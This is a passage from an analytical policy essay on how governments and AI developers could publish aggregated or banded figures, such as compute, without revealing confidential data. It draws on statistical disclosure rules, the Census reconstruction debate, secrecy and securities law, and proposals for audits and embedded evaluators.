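Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could take some of what developers tell them in confidence and publish it as an industry aggregate, a single total or average covering several developers. Statistical agencies already do this with confidential surveys of businesses and households. They have had to develop rules for doing so because a total can reveal the individual figures that went into it.

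### Totals with few contributors

Suppose five developers report their computing capacity to a government in confidence. They have 50, 35, 3, 1 and 1 units, and the government publishes only the total, 90. The second-largest developer subtracts its own 35 and learns that the other four have 55 units between them. The largest therefore has at most 55, which is only 10% more than its true 50.

A reader with no inside knowledge learns only that no developer has more than 90 units. The second-largest developer can estimate the largest one's figure most closely because it has the most to subtract from the total. It is also likely to be the largest developer's main rival.

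Many statistical agencies use the p% rule to block such totals. An agency withholds a total if:

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p ÷ 100) × x₁

T is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ is the second largest, and p is a percentage that the agency chooses. The left side is the sum of all the other contributions, which is also how much the second-largest contributor would overestimate the largest contribution. In the example, it is 90 − 50 − 35, or 5. If the agency sets p at 15, the right side is 7.5 and the agency withholds the total. If it sets p at 10, both sides are 5 and the total just passes.

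The rule assumes that the second-largest contributor knows nothing about the small ones. Suppose the three small developers had 10 units between them, for a total of 95. The second-largest could then work out only that the largest had at most 60, which is 20% too high, and the total would pass at a p of 15. But if public estimates put the small developers' combined capacity at 5 to 15 units, the second-largest could place the largest between 45 and 55, within 10% of the truth. A stricter version, the pq rule, accounts for such prior knowledge with q, the percentage within which a contributor can already estimate the others' values. It would suit the AI industry, where outsiders such as Epoch AI publish estimates of individual companies' capacity.

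Averages of percentages reveal less. If five developers' capital shares average 70%, a developer whose own share is 80% can calculate that the other four average 67.5%, but any one of those four could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This protection largely disappears if the agency weights the average by spending, because the average then mostly reflects the biggest spender's share.

Withholding one figure is often not enough. Suppose the five developers are American, and the 90 units are the capacity they use for training, which appears in a larger table:

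| Developers | Training | Serving users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Other | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| All | 130 | 130 | 260 |

If the agency withholds only the 90, readers can recover it by subtracting 60 from 150. If the agency withholds the 60 as well, readers can subtract 40 from 130 in the training column. To protect the 90, the agency has to withhold all four figures in the middle of the table and publish only the totals. Statisticians call the extra removals complementary suppression. Readers can still calculate that American training capacity is between 20 and 130 units, so the agency must check that this range is wide enough to protect the figure.

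### Changes between releases

Two totals that each pass the p% rule can together reveal a company's figure. Suppose the five developers have 30, 25, 15, 10 and 10 units, again totalling 90. The second-largest developer can work out only that the largest has at most 65 units, more than twice the true figure. By the next release, a sixth developer has joined and the total is 102. If the other figures haven't changed, anyone can subtract the first total from the second and learn that the newcomer has 12 units.

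In practice the others will have grown too, which partly hides the newcomer's figure. If readers think the first five grew by anything from 0% to 10%, they can place the newcomer between 3 and 12 units. But an agency can accidentally remove this protection by revising the earlier total to include the newcomer, so that its series is comparable over time. If the revised figure is 98, subtracting the original total shows that the newcomer had exactly 8 units at the time of the first release, however much the others grew afterwards.

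Readers can use the same subtraction when a company leaves the group, for example because it falls below a legal threshold for reporting. Waiting until two companies have joined doesn't keep their figures secret, because each of the two can subtract its own figure to find the other's. The agency could instead apply the p% rule to the change between releases as well as to each total, or publish growth only for companies that appear in both releases.

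### The Census Bureau's attack on its own tables

Nobody can check every subtraction by hand across thousands of tables. The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for individual census blocks, some of which have only one resident. The bureau first swapped some households between locations to protect them. It treated the resulting individual records as confidential but assumed that totals calculated from them needed no further protection.

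Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the records from the tables. For example, one table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident, who is White. Another shows that this person is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic, but no single table contains all of these facts.

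For larger blocks, the team used software to search for a list of people that fits every table. In one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one list fits. When the team sorted ages into 38 groups, only one list fit in 70% of inhabited blocks across the country, home to 97 million people. An outsider can confirm that a block has only one possible list from the published tables alone, and so can tell which of the rebuilt records are exact copies of the confidential ones.

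The team used only 34 of the 180 published sets of tables. An earlier version of the experiment used 32, and adding the other two, both about race, made the records of another 14.3 million people certain. A reviewer checking either one alone would have found nothing that identified those people.

The rebuilt records were also close to what people had told the census. Across the whole population, 91.9% of the records matched a real response on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% did when exact age replaced age group.

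Rebuilt records contain no names, so the team simulated an attacker who adds them. The attacker matches a database of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to the rebuilt records, then copies each person's race and ethnicity from the matching record. With commercial data from around 2010, the attacker found a match for 166 million people and got the race and ethnicity right for 68 million, or 41%. With accurate data, taken from the census itself, the attacker was right for 208.5 million of 268 million matches, or 78%.

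### Chance matches and the Bureau's reply

Before publishing the full paper, the Bureau had announced its first results, including a 46.48% match on exact age. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not compared this figure with random guessing. They simulated 10,000 blocks of people with random ages and sexes, then searched each block for further random combinations of age and sex and found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

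The match rate was also three times as high for large blocks as for small ones. If the method really recovered individuals, it should work best on small blocks. On a large block, almost any combination of age and sex will match somebody by chance.

Ruggles and Van Riper's simulation supports their argument less on the smallest blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, random guessing found the right age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched all the characteristics just over 20% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20% to the Bureau having to guess exact ages within five-year groups. They say anyone can rearrange one of the published tables into individual records that are nearly perfect except for exact ages. That explains the Bureau's low match rate, but it also supports the Bureau's claim that the tables revealed records it meant to keep confidential.

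Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, so a match with one of them proves little. Abowd and colleagues responded by measuring how much the possible reconstructions could differ. In 70% of blocks, only one reconstruction is possible. Nationwide, no possible reconstruction could differ from the confidential records by more than about 20%, again using age groups.

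To answer the argument about chance, the team compared the rebuilt records with two kinds of guessing. The percentages show how often an inference about race and ethnicity was right:

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | People who stand out, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt records | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Always guessing the block's most common answer | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
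| Guessing in proportion to the block's answers | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

The last column covers about 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common on their block, who are each the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block has only one solution. The attacker found a match for 2.4 million of them.

The critics were right about the population as a whole. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer worked better than the reconstruction. But that guess fails almost by definition for people who stand out, so proportional guessing is the fairer comparison for them, and the gap between 20% and 95% is far too large to be chance.

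The practical danger is harder to judge. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, says there is no documented case of an outsider using the decennial census to reveal a particular person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that the census asks about little that is sensitive and that an attacker could often find the same facts in public records. Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and suggest people would worry more if an attacker could discover a same-sex marriage or an adopted child.

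### Differential privacy and the privacy budget

A published statistic can support a correct guess about someone without revealing anything they reported. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone can guess that a resident is White with 96.7% confidence, even if that resident never filled in the form. Abowd and colleagues argue that agencies need to prevent inferences about a person that work only because the agency used that person's record.

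Differential privacy expresses this idea mathematically. A publication method M, which includes some random noise, is differentially private if the following holds for every set of possible results S, and for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one contributor's record:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The left side is the probability that the published result falls in S when the agency uses the first dataset. The right side is the same probability for the other dataset, multiplied by a factor that depends on ε (epsilon), the privacy loss. One person's record can make any result at most about 11% more likely if ε is 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely if ε is 1. When ε is small, readers learn little about whether any one record was in the dataset or what it contained.

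A common way to meet this condition is to add random noise to a figure before publishing it. The noise must be larger if a single contributor can change the figure more, or if the agency wants a smaller ε. For one widely used type of noise, the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the largest change one contributor can make, divided by ε.

The privacy losses of successive releases add up. If an agency publishes one figure with a loss of ε₁ and another with a loss of ε₂, using independent noise, one record can change the probability of seeing both results by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The agency can therefore set a privacy budget, a limit on the total loss from everything it publishes from the same data. With a budget of 1 and ten planned tables, it could allot 0.1 to each, but each table would then need ten times as much noise as a single table that used the whole budget. Statisticians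 have more refined ways of adding up the losses, but every new release still uses some of the budget.

The agency has to keep count of its releases because readers can reduce the noise by averaging them, without breaking any rule. Suppose it publishes the same figure 16 times, each time with fresh noise that has a standard deviation of 20%. The errors partly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 20% ÷ √16, or 5%. If the agency had instead added noise once and published that noisy figure 16 times, the standard deviation of the average would still be 20%, and the repeats would have used none of the budget.

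The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 data, their attacker was right about only 22% of the people who stand out, roughly the same as proportional guessing. When they instead swapped half of all households, the attacker was right 78% of the time.

Adding noise puts some deliberate error in nearly every local count, and this has become a political issue. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, both of which it oversees, from adding noise, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The department said that indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in its statistics. Both agencies must now choose between publishing less detail and publishing nothing. In Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau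 Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, officials concede that the rule will prevent them from publishing some data. While the order stands, neither agency could use noise to protect a total for AI developers.

### Why noise doesn't suit five developers

Even without the ban, differential privacy would work badly for a total covering so few companies. In a town of 100,000 people, by contrast, adding or removing one person changes the population count by only 1, so with an ε of 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, which nobody using the figure would notice.

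The five developers have a total of 90 units, and removing the largest lowers that total by 50. At the same ε, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 71 units. The published total would often be useless, and it would be negative about one time in 12. In practice, the agency would need even more noise, because it has to choose the amount without looking at the data. If it assumes that no developer has more than 100 units, the standard deviation is 141.

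The agency could make a weaker promise, to hide differences of up to 5 units in any developer's capacity rather than the whole of it. At an ε of 1, this takes noise with a standard deviation of about 7 units, or 8% of the total, which leaves the figure usable. But if the agency publishes a new total every quarter with fresh noise, the privacy loss over a year adds up to an ε of 4. To keep the yearly ε to 1, it would have to raise the standard deviation of each quarter's noise to about 28 units, almost a third of the total.

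### Applying these methods to AI reporting

An agency that publishes AI aggregates can still use the idea behind the privacy budget without adding noise, by checking before each release what readers could calculate from everything already public, including what the companies publish themselves. Suppose the second-largest of the five developers lists its shares and reveals in its accounts that it has 35 units. Any reader can now calculate that the largest has at most 55, which only the second-largest could do before. If the largest reveals its 50 units instead, readers can calculate that the second-largest has at most 40, about 14% above the true figure. A government can't stop companies from disclosing these figures, so it may have to withhold a total that was safe to publish the year before.

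Releases from different governments can also reveal a developer's figure when combined. If California published a total for five developers and the European Union published the same measure for four of them, the difference would be the fifth developer's figure. This could happen even if each office followed its own rules, and the offices could prevent it only by comparing their plans before publishing.

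Deciding on the tables in advance makes these checks manageable. The agency would choose the categories, dates and group of companies before it sees the data, and test every possible subtraction between them. It would refuse later requests for extra breakdowns, even reasonable ones, unless it had tested them against the existing tables. The drawback of a fixed plan is that the industry changes quickly, and a category that matters this year may matter little in two years. When the agency changes its tables, it can start a new series and leave the old figures unrevised.

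Reusing the same noise protects a figure only while the figure stays the same. Suppose the agency adds 18 to a total of 90 and publishes 108. When the total rises to 102, the agency adds the same 18 and publishes 120. Readers can subtract 108 from 120 to find that the true total rose by exactly 12.

A fixed reporting band avoids this problem as long as the total stays inside it. If the agency publishes "80 to 100" instead of 90, it can repeat the band every quarter without revealing anything more, even if the total moves to 95. If the total passes 100, the band changes and readers learn roughly when that happened. The agency must also keep the band's edges fixed. If it publishes "80 to 100" and then "85 to 105" for the same total, readers can work out that the total is between 85 and 100. American companies already use bands to report how many surveillance orders they receive.

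Publishing the five developers' total as a band of 80 to 100 would achieve the p% rule's purpose, which publishing the exact total did not. The second-largest developer could calculate only that the other four together had between 45 and 65 units, so its upper limit for the largest would be 65, which is 30% too high. The public would still know the total to within about 11% of the middle of the band, far more accurately than if the total had enough noise added to hide the largest developer.

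## How secrecy law treats harmless facts that add up

A statistical agency can plan its tables to limit what readers can calculate from them. American rules on official secrecy and surveillance reporting address a similar problem by letting the government withhold items that are harmless alone but revealing together. US securities law mostly leaves people free to combine whatever they have lawfully learned.

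### Classification by compilation

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules US agencies follow when they classify information (make it an official secret). No later order appears to have replaced it. Section 1.7(e) lets an official classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship". That relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

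Suppose the company in the chip-hours example were a government laboratory. Its March ratio and June total together reveal that the new model took 40 million chip-hours. Neither figure shows this alone, so it counts as an additional relationship. To classify the 40 million figure, the official must place it in one of the order's categories, such as scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. Disclosing it must also be reasonably likely to damage national security, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt, the figure stays unclassified.

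Unlike Anthropic's redaction rules, the order also forbids officials from withholding information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. But the order covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, so it would not normally apply to a private developer's own compute figures.

Classifying a combination does little good once every part of it is public. It is also hard for an agency to reclassify an item it has properly declassified and released. The agency head must personally approve this for each document, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is close to impossible for a number on the internet. An agency therefore does better to notice the combination early and hold back one of the parts. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS)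 reports that the US Navy told its classifiers to consider compilation when they update their guides, because the Navy stores and transmits so much data.

### The mosaic argument in court

The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request federal records. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* describes the exception for records "properly classified" under an executive order. These records can include compilations. An agency can classify an unreleased record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision on each document.

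The Supreme Court's best-known decision on the argument, *CIA v. Sims* (1985), involved a separate exemption, for information that other statutes protect. The requesters wanted the CIA to name the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, its secret research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names because the researchers were intelligence sources, and the institutions' names because a knowledgeable observer might use them to identify the researchers. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* reproduces the decision's much-quoted line that something that seems trivial to the uninformed "may appear of great moment" to a person with a broader view.

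David Pozen criticised this kind of reasoning in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, when he was a law student. He accepted that adversaries piece facts together, but argued that agencies made claims nobody could disprove. An agency can say that almost any document might complete a picture for somebody, and a judge who doesn't know what the adversary already has can't rule this out. The argument could therefore justify withholding nearly anything. According to the presenter of WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen considers the theory especially prone to abuse by its nature. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

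Jaffer (2010) makes a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*. He considers the theory uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but people usually offer it as an argument. According to Just Security, the government has invoked the theory increasingly often since the attacks of 11 September 2001 to resist requests for records.

The government argues that judges lack the broad view needed to assess the risk, and that explaining exactly how the facts fit together would reveal what it is trying to protect. The executive order allows for this problem. An official must normally record a brief reason for classifying a document, but can omit it if it would reveal more classified information. The government's argument is a good one when the danger is real, but an agency with a weak case can make the same argument, so somebody independent has to see the full explanation.

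### Bands for surveillance orders

The FBI can use national security letters to demand subscriber and transaction records from technology companies, but not the content of messages. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) can also cover content. Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of demands a company received as classified. It relaxed this policy after Edward Snowden leaked secret documents in 2013, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets companies report the totals in set ranges.

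U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* (2019) gives companies four options:

| What the company counts | Width of each band | Frequency | Required delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, content orders and non-content orders separately, with some further detail on non-content orders | 1,000 | Twice a year | None for letters, 180 days for orders |
| The same three categories without the further detail | 500 | Twice a year | None for letters, 180 days for orders |
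| All demands together | 250 | Twice a year | None |
| All demands together | 100 | Once a year | One year |

A company that wants to report in narrower bands must combine its categories, and for the narrowest bands it must also wait a year. Under the first two options, a company must wait 540 days before counting a FISA order concerning a new kind of product, even within a band. Without that delay, adversaries might learn from a report that the government had begun surveillance on the product.

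The lowest reporting band always includes zero. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many National Security* (2023) points out that a company reporting in bands of 500 would publish "0–499" whether it had received 20 national security letters or 498. If the lowest band started at 1, a company's first report in that band would reveal that the government had begun sending it letters.

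### Twitter's attempt to publish exact counts

In 2014 Twitter asked the FBI to approve a report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact counts, including any zeros, and much narrower ranges, such as 1–24 for all demands together. The FBI refused, and Twitter sued.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* in March 2023 (Bress and VanDyke, 2023). Judge Daniel Bress wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Lawrence VanDyke wrote a separate opinion. The government had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, by proving that the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

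Jay Tabb, a senior FBI official, told the court that the figures would reveal more in combination. He said exact counts over several periods would show where surveillance was growing or shrinking, and counts by type would suggest what the government could collect. If Twitter won, other companies would almost certainly publish similar figures, and adversaries could use the combined figures to decide which services were safe.

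Twitter objected that the government should have assessed its report individually, without considering what other companies might publish. Bress answered that an individual assessment can include the harm an adversary could do by reading Twitter's figures alongside other companies' figures.

The case also shows how a court can examine a combination of facts without making it public. The trial judge initially found the government's evidence insufficient. She ruled in its favour only after it submitted more detailed classified statements, which the appeal judges also read in private. Twitter's lawyer had passed a background check, but the government refused to show him the material, and the court upheld that refusal.

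This procedure partly answers Pozen. The judges could compare the claim with specific evidence, and the government had to improve its case. But nobody on Twitter's side could check the classified statements for mistakes. VanDyke thought the unclassified statement alone was enough, citing a Supreme Court decision under which the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle". The digital rights group EFF called the Twitter ruling "a new low in judicial deference" to classification and national security.

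### What successive bands reveal

Suppose a company receives these numbers of letters and reports them in bands of 500:

| Half-year | Exact number | Published band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 0–499 |
| 2 | 470 | 0–499 |
| 3 | 495 | 0–499 |
| 4 | 505 | 500–999 |

Exact figures would show a steady rise. The first three bands conceal it.

The fourth report reveals more because it shows that the number rose from at most 499 to at least 500. Readers who also know that the number never changes by more than 30 in half a year can place the third figure between 470 and 499 and the fourth between 500 and 529. Although the bands are 500 wide, the crossing narrows both numbers to a range of 30. Wider bands would make crossings rarer, but each crossing would reveal just as much.

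An exact total published elsewhere can also narrow the range a band leaves open. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the total number of national security letters every year. Suppose only four companies received letters, and each reported 0–499 for each half of the year. None could have received more than 998, so any three received at most 2,994. If the national total was 3,900, the fourth received at least 906.

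The real total reveals much less if the letters go to many companies, some of which publish nothing. But only a few companies develop the largest AI models, so if a government published an exact industry total and each developer published its own band, readers could do this calculation for AI.

### Securities law and the freedom to combine

A stock analyst might combine a company's accounts, its job adverts and a minor detail from a private conversation with its finance chief, and conclude that profits are about to fall. That conclusion can be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important given the total mix of available information. The analyst may still use it if the private detail was not material itself. Securities lawyers also call this the mosaic theory, but here it protects the person who combines the facts.

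The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") in *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000). If a company gives material non-public information to securities professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must also give that information to the public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and promptly if it wasn't.

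The SEC objected to a privileged few profiting from their access to company insiders rather than from "their skill, acumen, or diligence". An analyst who works out what two immaterial facts imply together is using skill, so the commission left companies free to give analysts such facts in private, even if one of them, without the company realising it, lets the analyst reach a material conclusion.

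Suppose the company in the chip-hours example had listed shares and gave its June total privately to one analyst instead of publishing it. If the total was immaterial, the company could do this even though the analyst might combine it with the March ratio and get 40 million. If the finance chief instead told her the 40 million, and that figure was material, the company would have to publish it at once.

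Regulation FD doesn't cover disclosures to the media, so under the rule a listed company could tell a journalist roughly what a model had cost to train, much as Anthropic told Ethan Mollick about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it told a fund manager and the cost was material, it would have to disclose the cost publicly.

The SEC narrowed Regulation FD after some commenters warned that fear of breaking it would stop companies from talking to outsiders. To punish a violation, the SEC must show that the company's staff knew, or were reckless in not knowing, that the information was both material and non-public, so a reasonable mistake about materiality is not enough. Investors can't sue for a breach of Regulation FD alone.

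### What a rule for AI developers could copy

The three sets of rules assign the work of proving and checking harm differently:

| Question | Classification by compilation | Surveillance bands | Regulation FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must show the harm? | The official must be able to describe it, and the agency must defend a refusal to release records in court | The government, if a company challenges the restriction | The SEC need not show harm, but must prove that the company disclosed material information knowingly or recklessly |
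| Who reviews the claim? | An impartial official or panel if someone with access challenges it, and courts in records cases | Courts, which can read classified evidence in private | The SEC, and courts if it brings a case |
| Do past releases count? | Yes, because they may supply the other items | Yes, including trends over time and other companies' figures | Yes, when judging whether new information is material |

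A rule for AI developers could copy the test for compilations. A developer that wanted to redact its June total would have to identify the March ratio, the 40 million chip-hours that the two figures reveal together, and the harm that would follow, not just assert that someone might combine the total with other information. The rule could also copy the order's ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment and its presumption against secrecy in cases of significant doubt.

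The Twitter case supports letting an independent reviewer see the full explanation in confidence. It also shows the drawback of letting no one on the other side see the evidence. Courts defer to the government on national security, but a developer protecting a commercial secret has no similar claim to deference, so its reviewer could demand more proof.

Classification also expires, normally after ten years and usually after no more than 25. AI companies replace their models much faster, so a rule could set far shorter periods for redacted compute figures. For figures that a developer reports repeatedly, a rule could use the surveillance law's fixed bands, which include zero. It could also apply that law's longer delay for new products to unreleased models.

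Regulation FD deals with unequal access to information. A similar rule could require a developer to publish important safety information that it has shared privately with favoured investors or customers. It would need exceptions for confidential reports to regulators and outside reviewers, because companies would be less willing to make those reports if they became public. The rule would also have to define what counts as important for safety, since information can matter to the public without affecting a share price.

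## Proposals for what to publish, aggregate or report in confidence

Some proposals are written specifically for AI developers, unlike secrecy and securities law. These proposals range from publishing almost all AI research to sharing information only with governments and auditors.

### Publishing nearly all research

The most open proposal belongs to AI 2040, a scenario and policy plan from July 2026. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each government can see how the other country's companies use their compute. It compares four options for what everyone else could learn:

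| Option | What leaves the research data centres | Estimated share of algorithms that leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documentation, but not model weights or much of the training data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved, finished models, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models, which go to other secure data centres, while researchers and auditors stay inside | About 14% |
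| Shutdown | Nothing new, because large-scale AI research stops | Not applicable |

"Algorithms" here means methods for building and training models. The plan describes its percentages as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts, and it invites security experts to make their own. Even under total transparency, the estimated leak is below 100%, presumably because some progress comes from better datasets, many of which would stay secret.

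The plan recommends total research transparency. Companies would do their research in special data centres with two databases. One would hold model weights and other sensitive material that no human can read. The other would hold code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database or pay for an AI system to search it and write a report, and a public log would record everything that left.

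To make stealing weights harder, the data centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, copying a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 12 days. The cap would slow a thief, but somebody would still have to spot the theft in the log.

The writers accept the leaks because they fear bad regulation more than secret AI projects. When only officials and company employees can see the evidence, officials have to rely on experts whose employers they regulate. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could find mistakes in a developer's safety arguments. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because competitors would see them immediately, and it would be harder to train hidden loyalties into a model. To limit how much the leaks help secret projects, the two governments would restrict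 the development of new algorithms.

The estimates also suggest that redacting reports protects methods only modestly. Moving from total to filtered transparency reduces the leak by 20 percentage points, because researchers who leave the building still remember what they learned. Reducing the leak to 14% would require confining the researchers.

The plan concedes that total transparency might discourage companies from running tests that could make them look bad, and that the leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose it. The argument for accepting leaks depends heavily on the agreement with China. Without that agreement, nothing would limit new algorithms or stop a secret project from using the published ones.

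### The case for keeping methods and plans secret

Copying an algorithm costs a competitor far less than building a data centre, and a developer can't take the algorithm back once it is out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that there are probably other, undisclosed cases. A hostile state could use stolen or published methods to get more out of its chips.

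Redwood Research, however, argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce". If this is right, leaked methods would do less harm, but publishing them would also do less to help smaller developers catch up.

Compute plans are sensitive for different reasons. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argues that training dates and compute could reveal a model's release date, performance and cost to competitors, who might then bring forward their own releases to beat it. This argument is strongest before a training run and weaker once the model is on sale. Naming the data centre could also attract cyberattacks, although Belfield expects the location of the largest training runs to become increasingly obvious anyway.

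### Graded access before and during training

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to be open about their safety work unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Belfield examines what this promise could mean before a training run starts. He lists eight kinds of information that a company could share:

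- when training will start and end
- how much compute it will use
- what the training data contains
- how capable and risky the company expects the model to be
- how the company will monitor it during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it
- how the company will protect the model
- who will test the model, and with what time and resources.

For several of these, including dates and compute, Belfield sets out the benefits and drawbacks without deciding whether companies should tell the public or only governments. He is firmer that the public should learn whether a company considers its security protections sufficient, and that only governments should get details that could help an attacker. He sees little reason to hide who will test the model, since companies usually publish this afterwards in system cards.

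Belfield also wants governments to compare the items with each other. Suppose a company tells its government that it will train a model for 90 days on 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would supply about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. If the company also says it expects to use 10²⁷ FLOP, officials should ask why the figures don't match.

If the company publishes the dates and the size of the cluster but reports the compute in confidence, a rival can do the same calculation and work out the compute. Belfield weighs the commercial sensitivity of each item separately, so a government that followed his list could miss this.

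An earlier proposal starts from the recipients. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, divide information as follows:

| Information | Governments | Other developers taking part | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and use, including architecture, compute and data | Yes | No | No |
| Risks and harms, including test results and incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
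| Safeguards and risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own. A report of a safety incident would describe what happened without giving the model's architecture, training method, compute or data. Different government agencies could receive different material. For example, details of a cyber weapon might go only to the agency responsible for cybersecurity.

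Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A method for making a model follow instructions can be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so it isn't clear whether rivals should see it.

They also suggest removing the developer's name from damaging reports, but warn that readers may be able to infer it from the tests described. For example, a score on CoBench, Anthropic's own test, would point to Anthropic.

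### Auditors who publish conclusions

Brundage and colleagues argue that public information can't establish whether a developer is safe, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take expertise to interpret. They propose independent auditors who see the secrets and publish their conclusions. An audit could offer one of four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | Evidence about compute | Rough cost |
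|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's word | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Records of how the company allocates compute | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Detailed accounts that should expose major hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

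They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

The company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions.

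A conclusion can reveal much less than the evidence behind it. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor confirms that a company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Readers learn that the company kept its promise without learning its total compute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly has evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly whether they hold.

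Auditors can also combine what they learn from several companies. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to turn assessments of individual developers into public reports on the whole industry. Such reports can reveal a weakness without embarrassing the company responsible, but readers can't tell which company to distrust. Companies worry that a shared auditor might pass knowledge from one client to another.

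### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an Anthropic employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These "embedded" evaluators could observe training and speak to staff, while outside testers usually see little more than the finished model. Amodei said the embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control".

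The two companies were less generous in negotiations, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposed safeguards included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

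Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact only confidential information and would let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy that already had a joint business group with the company. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

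On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Anthropic said it would show evaluators commercially sensitive material, such as compute and training information, that it would not show the public. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November.

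On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz hopes it is a step towards that access.

He also welcomes OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Outsiders might use a series of such figures to estimate training compute, much as they tried to estimate GPT-4's size from a chart of its errors.

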